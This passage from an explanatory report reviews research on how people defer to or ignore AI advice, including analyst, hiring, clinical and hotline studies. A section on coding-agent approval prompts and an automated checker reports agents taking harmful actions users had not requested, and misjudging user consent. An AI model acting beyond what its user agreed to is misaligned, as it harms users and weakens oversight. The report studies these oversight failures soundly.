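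The 15% is easy to overinterpret. The questionnaire asked for reasons, and people giving a reason usually don't say where they got it. An analyst who learned about difference-in-differences from a textbook wouldn't cite the textbook when explaining why the method suits the data. Some repetition would also occur without any influence, because each option has only a few standard arguments and a trained analyst knows most of them. The nearly verbatim answers are harder to explain this way.

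The feeling of ownership is better evidence of a blind spot. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a similar result from an older experiment without AI. Researchers gave real estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices, and the listed price swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, while the agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgment.

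Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. This is a serious problem for any audit that depends on reviewers' own accounts. The analysts' written reasons were often good, and a board member who read them would have found an expert confidently explaining a sound method.

### Why the agent had so much influence

On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, except that many analysts probably had no view yet for the agent to shift. The agent also gave arguments for each preference, rather than just a starting number, and the analyst could later use those arguments in a report.

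The analysts rarely sought opposing arguments. On 39% of the choices, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent colleague might choose differently, and Herdagdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". They suggest that agents present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first.

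None of research experience, self-rated skill, education or trust in AI predicted who would resist the AI's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial. The trial had 50 participants, all of whom had passed the same test, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

Experts did behave differently in another kind of task. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) watched 20 professionals use an agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more finished more of the test, but their solutions were more often invalid. Those with more expertise were more likely to break the task into parts and examine the agent's output, but they finished less of the test.

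The two findings are compatible because an expert who checks the work closely can spot an invalid solution but finds no error in a defensible choice that the agent carried out correctly. The expert may even take the absence of errors as a reason to accept the choice. Cornelißen sees the same risk for design decisions in code review.

### Would an ordinary agent have the same effect?

The researchers told the agent to take a side and argue for it. Everyday assistants don't usually have such instructions, and one that described both options evenly might have had much less influence. The trial also did not examine what happens when an agent picks an option and writes the code without mentioning that there was a choice, as an ordinary agent may do. An analyst can't object to a choice she hasn't noticed. For these two reasons, the trial may either overstate or understate what happens in normal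 use.

Agents favor some options even when no one assigns them a side. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Agents in the trial argued for different sides because a coin flip assigned them, but analysts who use the same product outside the trial are likely to hear the same side.

The consequences for agreement between experts can be estimated. Suppose unaided analysts would split evenly on a choice, and that each one follows an agent with a fixed lean 86% of the time. Two analysts who worked separately would then agree with probability

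0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

instead of 0.50. They would agree on all four choices about a third of the time, rather than one time in sixteen. A board that commissioned two reports to be safe might see the match as confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in safety reviews of AI itself.

The shared tendency may depend on the product. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (Alizadeh, 2026) compared two coding agents on the same social science problem. With default instructions, one agent fitted an average of about 55 statistical models per run and the other about 18. Under biased instructions, the shifts in the two agents' analytical choices were almost uncorrelated (−0.03 across 193 decisions). Many of these shifts may be noise, since the comparison used few runs. Still, an organization that wants two independent analyses has some reason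 to use agents from different developers, and more reason to have one analyst work without an agent.

The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and its participants had no stake in the cooperative. An analyst who had worked at Greenfields for ten years might know that the members care about cost, not land, and could have made the first choice before the agent responded. The foundation director is more like this analyst than like the participants. The 72-point effect is best read as what can happen when skilled people work in an unfamiliar field, as consultants and officials who have just changed departments often do.

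Herdagdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan late, after 17 of the 50 participants had begun. Researchers register a plan before collecting data so that they can't choose the analysis that gives the most striking result. The late registration hardly affects the main finding, because no reasonable choice of analysis would produce a 72-point effect if there were none. It's a better reason for caution about the weaker results, where a small change in method could move a p-value across the significance threshold.

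### Fewer serious errors with the agent

Taking the agent away may not be a good remedy, because the analysts who worked without one did worse. Of the 61 people recruited, 11 chose not to use AI. Graders who didn't know who had used the agent found serious errors of method or code in 6 of those 11 analyses (55%), compared with 3 of the 50 from AI users (6%). The people who worked without AI also took longer, a median of 90 minutes compared with 65.

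Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in errors. The standard 95% intervals for the two groups don't overlap, running from about 23% to 83% for the group without AI and from about 1% to 17% for the group with it.

Selection might explain it, however, because participants chose whether to have an agent, and the coin flip determined only what each agent argued for. People who turn down a coding agent in 2026 may be out of practice with current tools or less interested in the task. They may also be unusually confident, which could make them check their work less. Any of these would raise their error rate even if the agent made no difference. To measure how much the agent helped, the researchers would have had to randomly assign people to work with or without it.

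It is still quite plausible that the agent prevented many errors, since AI is good at writing correct statistical code. This would not count against the main finding, because the agent could correct errors while also settling the judgment calls. Correcting errors may even increase its influence on those calls, if an analyst who sees the agent fix her code also starts to trust it on what the cooperative should value.

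### Choosing among equally qualified candidates

A University of Washington experiment reversed the direction of AI advice in hiring. The researchers asked 528 people, recruited online in the United States, to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each job, a participant saw five résumés and picked three people to interview. The researchers made four of the applicants equally qualified, two of them white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the purpose of the study.

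Each participant did this four times, first without AI advice and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The bias could favor either white or non-white applicants. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was, and they based the moderate level on biases they had measured in real language models.

Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, people picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates. With moderately biased advice, they favored whichever group the AI favored. When the advice was severely biased, recommending applicants of only one race, they followed it about 90% of the time.

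That 90% isn't directly comparable to the 86% in the analyst trial, because someone who picked three of the four qualified applicants at random would include any particular one 75% of the time. The reversal is more informative, because the same pool of people favored white applicants when given one kind of advice, non-white applicants when given the other, and neither group when given none.

Kyra Wilson, who led the study, said that people accepted the AI's biases unless the bias was obvious. The results look somewhat worse than this, since people mostly followed even a system that recommended candidates of only one race, which is a fairly obvious bias. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to detect unconscious preferences. The participants were not necessarily hiring managers and no one was actually hired, so people with more at stake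 might have been more careful.

Unlike the analyst trial, the experiment shows how deferring to an AI can produce discrimination even when no single decision looks wrong. Each participant had to leave out at least one qualified applicant, and any choice among equals was defensible, so using the AI's recommendation to break the tie is hardly a failure of judgment in one case. But suppose a company fills 100 shortlists this way, with one qualified applicant left out of each. If the system always favors white applicants and managers always let it break the tie, the person left out will be non-white all 100 times, when a fair process would give about 50.

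This is a problem for any organization that relies on human review to catch bias. A reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time cannot notice a pattern across many. The university cites a survey in which 80% of organizations that used AI hiring tools said they never rejected an applicant without human review.

### Screening innovations with and without reasons

Both of these experiments gave people one form of advice throughout, so neither can show how much the AI's stated reasons contributed. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 study by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues at Harvard Business School and elsewhere, varied the reasons. Working with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, the researchers asked 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 entries to a competition on health equity.

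One group of evaluators worked alone. A second saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail an entry, and a third saw a recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it.

Seeing the AI's rationale made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed its recommendation on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, which call for personal judgment, evaluators who saw the rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the verdict. This held for both experts and non-experts.

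The recommendations reflected the model's own assessment rather than being randomly assigned, so an evaluator who agreed with the AI might have reached the same conclusion alone. Comparing the two groups with AI avoids this problem because only one of them saw the model's reasons. The comparison suggests that explanations influence evaluators most where evaluators have the least to check them against. An evaluator can check whether an entry has a working prototype, but if the AI's reason is that an idea isn't original enough, she can only decide whether she agrees.

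Designers often add explanations so that people can evaluate advice instead of accepting it blindly. Here the explanations led evaluators to accept more advice on the subjective questions. Whether that is bad depends on whether the evaluators learned something from the explanations.

### Persuaded or deferring?

An analyst who adopts the agent's option may have found its argument convincing, or may have been ready to accept whatever it suggested. In the analyst trial, the agent always gave an argument for the option it leaned toward, so both explanations predict that people will choose the option selected by coin flip.

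The other evidence from the trial is consistent with both deference and persuasion. The 39% of choices on which people took no position and asked for no alternatives look like deference, as does the one-line reply from the analyst with the 40-minute plan, but someone can also read an argument closely, be convinced, and type "okay". The repeated arguments look like persuasion, but the analysts wrote them down in a questionnaire after the work was over. Someone who had accepted a method without thinking would still have to give a reason for it, and the agent's argument would be the easiest one to give.

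The innovation-screening result shows that a verdict with reasons influences evaluators more than a verdict alone. But a written rationale can have this effect without its arguments persuading anyone, because it makes a recommendation look carefully considered even to someone who skims it. Researchers could distinguish persuasion from deference by giving some evaluators good reasons and others poor ones for the same verdict. Evaluators who weigh the arguments should follow the verdict more often when the reasons are good, while those who defer should follow it about equally often in both cases.

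Another experiment would show every analyst the best case for both options and use the coin only to decide which option the agent says it prefers. If analysts still favored that option, that would be evidence that they defer to the agent. If the effect disappeared, the original result probably occurred because analysts had heard only one side.

Iqbal took a third approach and had participants think aloud as they worked. This gives researchers a record of people's reasons before they make a choice, rather than a justification afterward. However, explaining oneself to a listener may prompt thinking that people skip when they are alone.

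新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, who called the result of the analyst trial a classic case of subliminal manipulation. That seems to misdescribe what the agent did. It stated its opinion openly, gave honest reasons, and left the analyst free to disagree. The only thing hidden was why it held that opinion.

Even so, the hidden coin flip was relevant. An adviser's choice of side is evidence only if the adviser is more likely to favor an option when that option is better. A coin flip is equally likely to select either option, so analysts should have given the agent's preference no weight, although its arguments could still be informative. An analyst who knew about the coin flip would have had an obvious reason to ask for the arguments on the other side.

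The analysts could reasonably have assumed that the agent's preference was informative. In ordinary use it often is, since a model trained on much published research may have a good sense of which methods experts prefer for a given kind of data. This is the best defense of the analysts' deference, and it makes deferring look more sensible than the coin does. The defense is stronger for the choice of comparison method than for the choice between land and money, which depends on what Greenfields values.

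Whether the analyst was persuaded or deferred, the board gets no second opinion, but the difference matters for fixing the problem. More time might help an analyst who accepts suggestions without thinking, but one who was persuaded would spend it considering the same one-sided case.

Turner proposes a standard for his own work that bears on both. Before he puts his name on an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the research question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. Many of the analysts could have met the first requirement by repeating what the agent had told them, but to meet the second they would have had to rerun the analysis with the alternative choices.

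## Experiments in which the AI's advice can be marked right or wrong

When a question has a known answer, researchers can tell whether following the AI's advice helped or hurt, and they can count under-reliance as well as over-reliance. Nobody can tell whether following the agent made the Greenfields analysts' work worse, because both options for each choice were defensible.

A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit, and a reviewer has to check that the case meets a list of requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who saw an AI recommendation on each requirement with people who saw none. The study counted over-reliance when the AI was wrong, the assisted person followed it, and unassisted people got the requirement right. It counted appropriate reliance when the AI was right, the assisted person agreed,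 and unassisted people got the requirement wrong. Assisted people caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its wrong advice.

Many other experiments give people a lot of wrong advice, since that is the quickest way to see whether they copy it. Their results show how people respond to an error, but not how much harm copying does when errors are rare.

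### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Most experiments on advice score people only as right or wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also counted how often people declined to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people recruited online the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They chose questions that Step 3.5 Flash, a language model, nearly always got wrong, and some participants had access to its answers.

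A blank, random typing or "I don't know" counted as withholding judgment, while a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Paid for accuracy? | Withheld without AI | Withheld with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
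| | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of the payment | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer always on screen | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Without payment, they answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Some must therefore have given up answers they would have gotten right, rather than using the AI only for questions they would have skipped. People with AI were also much more confident. In the second experiment, their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 75.9, compared with 29.6 for people without AI. Among those paid for accuracy, the averages were 73.5 and 37.7.

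Participants in the paid groups earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for withholding an answer, so it made sense to answer only if they were at least 50% sure. Payment made people request the AI's answer less often, on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3 in the third experiment. It also raised the share of correct answers in the AI groups by 5 to 7 percentage points. But it did little to restore people's willingness to withhold an answer. In the third experiment's paid groups, people without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, and lost an average of about 3 cents over six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents.

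A better payment scheme might help more. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that bonuses improved results when they targeted the cases where human judgment was most valuable. But to award such bonuses, an employer would need to know which cases those are and which answers are correct.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in withholding can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was almost always wrong. Their argument would be more convincing if the participants could have known how unreliable it was. Someone whose chatbot usually answers factual questions well has some reason to believe it about the turtle. The experiments also don't show what happens when the AI is usually right, in which case people would often do better to accept its answer than to say "I don't know". Three stronger models the researchers tried were frequently correct on five of the six questions.

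The finding is still worrying for deferral. As with the wildlife photos, a system that defers when it is unsure hands over the cases on which its drafts are least reliable. The reviewer may be unsure too, and at work "I don't know" usually leads to something useful, such as another test, a phone call or a colleague's opinion. The foundation director might have decided that she needed to talk to someone who knew the chemist's field if she hadn't already had a letter to sign. So an unsure system and an unsure person can produce a firm decision, and the person may feel quite confident about it.

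### Physicians who saw the evidence against the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers who keep following bad advice eventually notice the results. Its two experiments involved a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. According to the instructions, an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

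The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered if they got the drug and 20% if they didn't. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Label | Share given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
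|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices may explain why the evidence didn't correct them. In the first experiment, a physician who treated patients at the average rates would see these shares recover:

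- High sensitivity: 0.893 × 0.70 + 0.107 × 0.20 ≈ 65%
- Low sensitivity: 0.557 × 0.70 + 0.443 × 0.20 ≈ 48%

The label seems to predict recovery only because the physician gave the drug more often to patients with that label. To find the error, she would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. In the second experiment, both groups recovered equally often, but she would see the drug followed by a recovery about 16 times in one group and 8 times in the other. In both experiments, physicians who gave more doses to the low-sensitivity group also rated the drug as more effective for that group. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

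With the drug that worked, following the labels reduced the number of recoveries. The average physician treated about 10 fewer of the 30 low-sensitivity patients than of the 30 high-sensitivity ones. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, about 5 more low-sensitivity patients would have recovered if she had treated them as often as the high-sensitivity ones.

It is less clear how much of this was due to AI, because no group of physicians worked without labels or with labels from a human specialist. A label from a hospital laboratory might have had the same effect. Part of the error with the useless drug probably had nothing to do with labels, since people tend to credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway. But the labels do account for the 20-point gap between the two groups.

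Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring may have been reasonable. Physicians learn to follow established classification systems, and those in the study knew nothing else about the disease or how well the AI had been tested. That is a fair defense of their early treatment decisions, but a weaker one of their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

An organization that expects its reviewers to learn from results should therefore ask which results they will see. The foundation is worse off than these physicians, who at least learned what happened to the patients they left untreated.

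### Cardiologists who kept their own readings

People also ignore good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them from patients with severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Each cardiologist read every scan once with an AI system's output and once without it, with a four-week break between the two rounds.

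The AI flagged all 100 severe cases and 18 of the other 100. The cardiologists identified 83.8% of the severe cases with its help and 79.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.073). On average, each cardiologist using the AI still missed about 16 severe cases that it had flagged. Some of these misses may have been reasonable disagreements, because the answer key came from other cardiologists who had read the same scans.

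The cardiologists also read 24% faster with the AI, but none of the five consistently accepted its recommendations. An auditor would therefore have been wrong to treat their shorter reading times as a sign of rubber-stamping.

Playford and colleagues conclude that reporting habits changed least among the most experienced cardiologists. This is plausible, but five readers are too few to establish it, and the pattern was not statistically significant. When the researchers left out one reader, who had been certified for more than five years and had not improved, the other four showed a significant gain in accuracy. This analysis is weak evidence because they chose to do it after seeing the results. The company that makes the AI sponsored the study, employs one author and pays consulting fees to two others, although it is unlikely to have wanted a finding that doctors ignore its product.

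*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. People discount human advisers too. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way toward an adviser's view, although averaging that view with their own would have been more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians who dismissed alerts and others whose trust collapsed after they saw an AI make a mistake, even though the AI was performing as well as expected. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance more common overall than over-reliance.

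People may follow an AI's advice even if they say they distrust it. In one experiment on chest X-rays, radiologists rated the quality of advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but still relied on it.

### When people copy and when they ignore advice

That experiment is one of 35 that Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, with 19,774 participants in total. They included only studies of automation bias or over-reliance, so their review can't show whether copying is more common than distrust, but it is more useful for understanding what makes copying likely.

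Expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice, but not reliably. The clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A product that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust, so the size of these drops is not an estimate for real clinics.

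In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, the most experienced doctors were better both at rejecting bad advice and at accepting good advice, which is the opposite of what the cardiologist study suggests. The study scored medical students and doctors diagnosing ear infections on two failures, adopting a wrong diagnosis from the AI and keeping their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. As experience grew, the first score fell from 1.4 among students to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years' experience, and the second fell from 1.1 to 0.68.

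In one experiment, 9,000 people had to identify airplanes with advice from an AI. Those who knew very little about AI tended to reject the advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew the most came closest to relying on it the right amount.

Heavy workloads and short deadlines make copying more likely, and much of the effect seems to depend on how hard the advice is to check. Romeo and Conti found that people who put more effort into checking made better decisions. In a hiring experiment, people checked more when warned that the AI could make mistakes, but stressing that they were responsible for the decision made no significant difference. This is discouraging for organizations that rely on a signature to make reviewers careful. Payment for accuracy did change behavior in the film experiments, perhaps because it depended on each answer rather than on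 a general sense of duty.

Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check, but they can also make it easier to believe without making it easier to check. In a maze-solving experiment, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking less work. Heatmaps of areas an AI had flagged as suspicious improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which fluent explanations of wrong diagnoses lowered accuracy by about 21%. Practicing physicians' performance held steady, while medical students deferred more to the wrong advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled earlier experiments and found that adding explanations to AI advice improved performance only slightly on average. Studies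 with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

Three of the 35 studies found no general tendency to copy the AI's advice. Participants followed advice that matched what they already believed and resisted the rest. In one study, participants deciding on teachers' contracts were more willing to act on a low algorithmic score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when the name was Dutch. In such a case the reviewer still uses her own judgment, but the AI's advice supports a prejudice she might otherwise have questioned.

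### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put a typical assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted ones. But in the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

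That average loss combines losses from overriding a better AI with losses from copying a worse one, so it does not measure rubber-stamping. A reviewer who approved every draft would do exactly as well as the AI alone, so she would show no loss whenever the AI performed better than she did alone.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from an earlier round of this research. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Under the simple copying model from the insurance example, the share of answers that people copied would be

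(0.69 − 0.55) / (0.73 − 0.55) ≈ 78%

These people would have done better by copying everything.

The earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found that people working with AI outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with. This is encouraging for deferral, since a good system hands over the cases on which the human is stronger. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks. Experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways, so this finding justifies testing the idea but doesn't prove that it works.

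Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspect that the experiments underestimate how well people and AI can perform together, because participants rarely get a chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis had conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. In conditions with AI explanations but no such feedback, the person and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although this estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

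People who see the correct answer can tell whether the AI was right even when they ignored its advice. In the experiments on physicians, the physicians learned only the outcome of the choice they had made, which may explain why they still trusted the labels despite getting feedback after every patient. Feedback at work is usually closer to what the physicians got, and it tends to arrive much later.

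### Questions without a right answer

Most of the protections in these experiments depend on there being an error to find. An experienced radiologist resists a wrong suggestion because the image doesn't fit it, and a warning that the AI makes mistakes gives her a reason to look. The letter about the chemist contains no mistake, so the same skill and warning may do nothing for the director. Nobody can pay her for accuracy or show her the correct answer afterwards. The protective effect of expertise is among the better-supported findings on factual tasks, but it may therefore be much weaker on judgment calls, and the small analyst trial found no sign of it.

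Under-reliance has no clear meaning either when a question has no correct answer. A cardiologist who overrides a correct flag misses a sick patient, but a director who discards a sound letter has only disagreed with it. Evidence that people often ignore good advice therefore does not show that they judge independently on such questions. The cardiologists also had years of training in reading those scans and firm opinions about them, while many of the Greenfields analysts had no view before the agent gave them one.

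Withholding judgment is easier to study because researchers can count it without an answer key. The foundation could have its assistant attach a letter to a random half of the proposals it defers, then compare how often the director asks for more information before deciding with and without a letter. If she asked much less often when there was a letter, the letters may have answered her questions, or they may have stopped her from asking any. Reading the questions she asked about the proposals without letters would help to tell which.

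## How people review AI output in real use

Most people in the experiments reviewed an AI's output for an hour or two and knew that researchers were watching. People who review AI output at work see similar material every day, between other tasks, and the only record of their review is usually a click or a signature. Some of these records are now public, and the reviews they document range from careful to almost nonexistent.

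### Approval prompts in a coding agent

Until August 2026, Claude Code, the coding agent that the Greenfields analysts used, normally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. The agent can also present a plan before a larger task, and users rejected 39% of the plans. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate for prompts and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

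A developer who approves 97% of a coding agent's requests may still be reviewing them carefully, because many of the requests are harmless, such as running tests. Careless review can produce the same rate. Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, and a careful developer would reject 30 of them. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 approves 97%, and so does one who rejects 30 at random and stops only about one of the bad commands.

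Users' settings are better evidence that many didn't want to review commands at all. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, which can be sensible in an isolated test environment. Because of these settings, the 97% covers only the prompts that people had left on.

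The 39% shows that Claude Code's users do reject some of what it proposes. But a plan is more likely than a single command to contain something the user dislikes, and it arrives once, at a natural pause in the work. Reviewing a plan is also closer to a judgment call, and for judgment calls the rejection rate has the same weakness as the foundation director's two changed words. A developer who sends back a plan because it names the wrong testing library may have accepted the overall design without noticing that the agent had made a choice.

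### One dangerous command

Testing whether reviewers notice a bad command requires planting one, a method that can also be used to audit review at work. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect, but the vendor recorded the answer.

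The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. A system that stopped a command whenever either the tester or auto mode objected would therefore have caught 943, or 89.6%, which is about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers caught a smaller share of the commands that auto mode missed than of the rest. At the same rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Bondi and colleagues saw the same pattern with wildlife photos.

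Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Habit or tiredness would explain the decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly from the start.

The testers probably did worse than working developers would, because the setting was artificial. They weren't working on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. They knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, but they didn't know what was being evaluated. A developer would surely stop a command that would delete her own database more than 13.6% of the time, but to match auto mode she would have to stop such commands at more than six times the testers' rate.

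Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption. The comparison depends heavily on which dangerous commands the study used. An earlier version of the check did less well on harder material, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. The company's engineers wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

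Anthropic's data from ordinary use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

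Even with generous allowances for all this, the experiment makes it hard to defend a long series of permission prompts as a safety measure. It is much better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97% figure, because reviewers should have stopped every one of these commands.

### What an automated check leaves undecided

Auto mode solves the attention problem, since a model doesn't get bored after 50 prompts. Whether a command will wipe a database usually has a right answer, and the more accurate checker should handle questions like that.

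Approving a command also used to settle whether the developer wanted it done. The check instead predicts whether she consents, and even an accurate prediction doesn't mean she has given consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite a shared project's history.

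Some decisions involve no dangerous command. Suppose the agent plans to keep customers' records for seven years instead of one, because old records make faults easier to trace. Every step is safe and reversible, so an automated check for destructive actions would not block any of them. But how long to keep the records is still a choice between privacy and convenience that the company should make.

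A developer who clicked through every prompt wasn't making that choice either, so she loses little with auto mode. It also removes the misleading record of her approvals, which is an improvement. The company still has to work out which choices a person should see, and researchers have begun to propose ways to support people who oversee agents. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Removing the routine prompts might leave them more attention for those reviews. The high rejection rate for plans makes this plausible, but the tester experiment didn't examine it.

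### A hotline with faulty scores

Public agencies have relied on human review of algorithms for longer than software developers have, and one agency accidentally provided an unusually good test of that review. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored calls from 1 to 20 to help them decide which cases to send for investigation. The score estimated the risk that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the risk of removal was high enough, the tool labeled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to turn it away.

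The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros, so staff had seen wrong scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. The fault was similar to the swap test for circular deference because it changed the tool's output while the family stayed the same.

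Staff investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had received it by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The results mostly supported their decisions. The agency later provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases it investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

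Staff went along with a mistaken label 57% of the time, but not all of that was copying, because they would have investigated some of those families without any label. They investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after the tool arrived, and nobody knows what the rate would have been for these particular cases. The 9-point drop from 66% to 57% shows that staff had some ability to tell wrong labels from right ones, but it doesn't measure how much the wrong labels swayed them.

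The tool clearly changed what staff did. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. Yet among the cases that qualified afterwards, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. This is puzzling because, if the scores caused the increase, it should have been smaller where the scores were far too low.

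Part of the answer may be that the researchers recalculated the scores later, when a case file could contain new information, such as a different suspected abuser. If investigations turned up some of it, the recalculated scores would make staff look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the technical fault. Results from the later investigations also suggest that staff were finding risk that the tool had missed.

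### Denials signed in bulk

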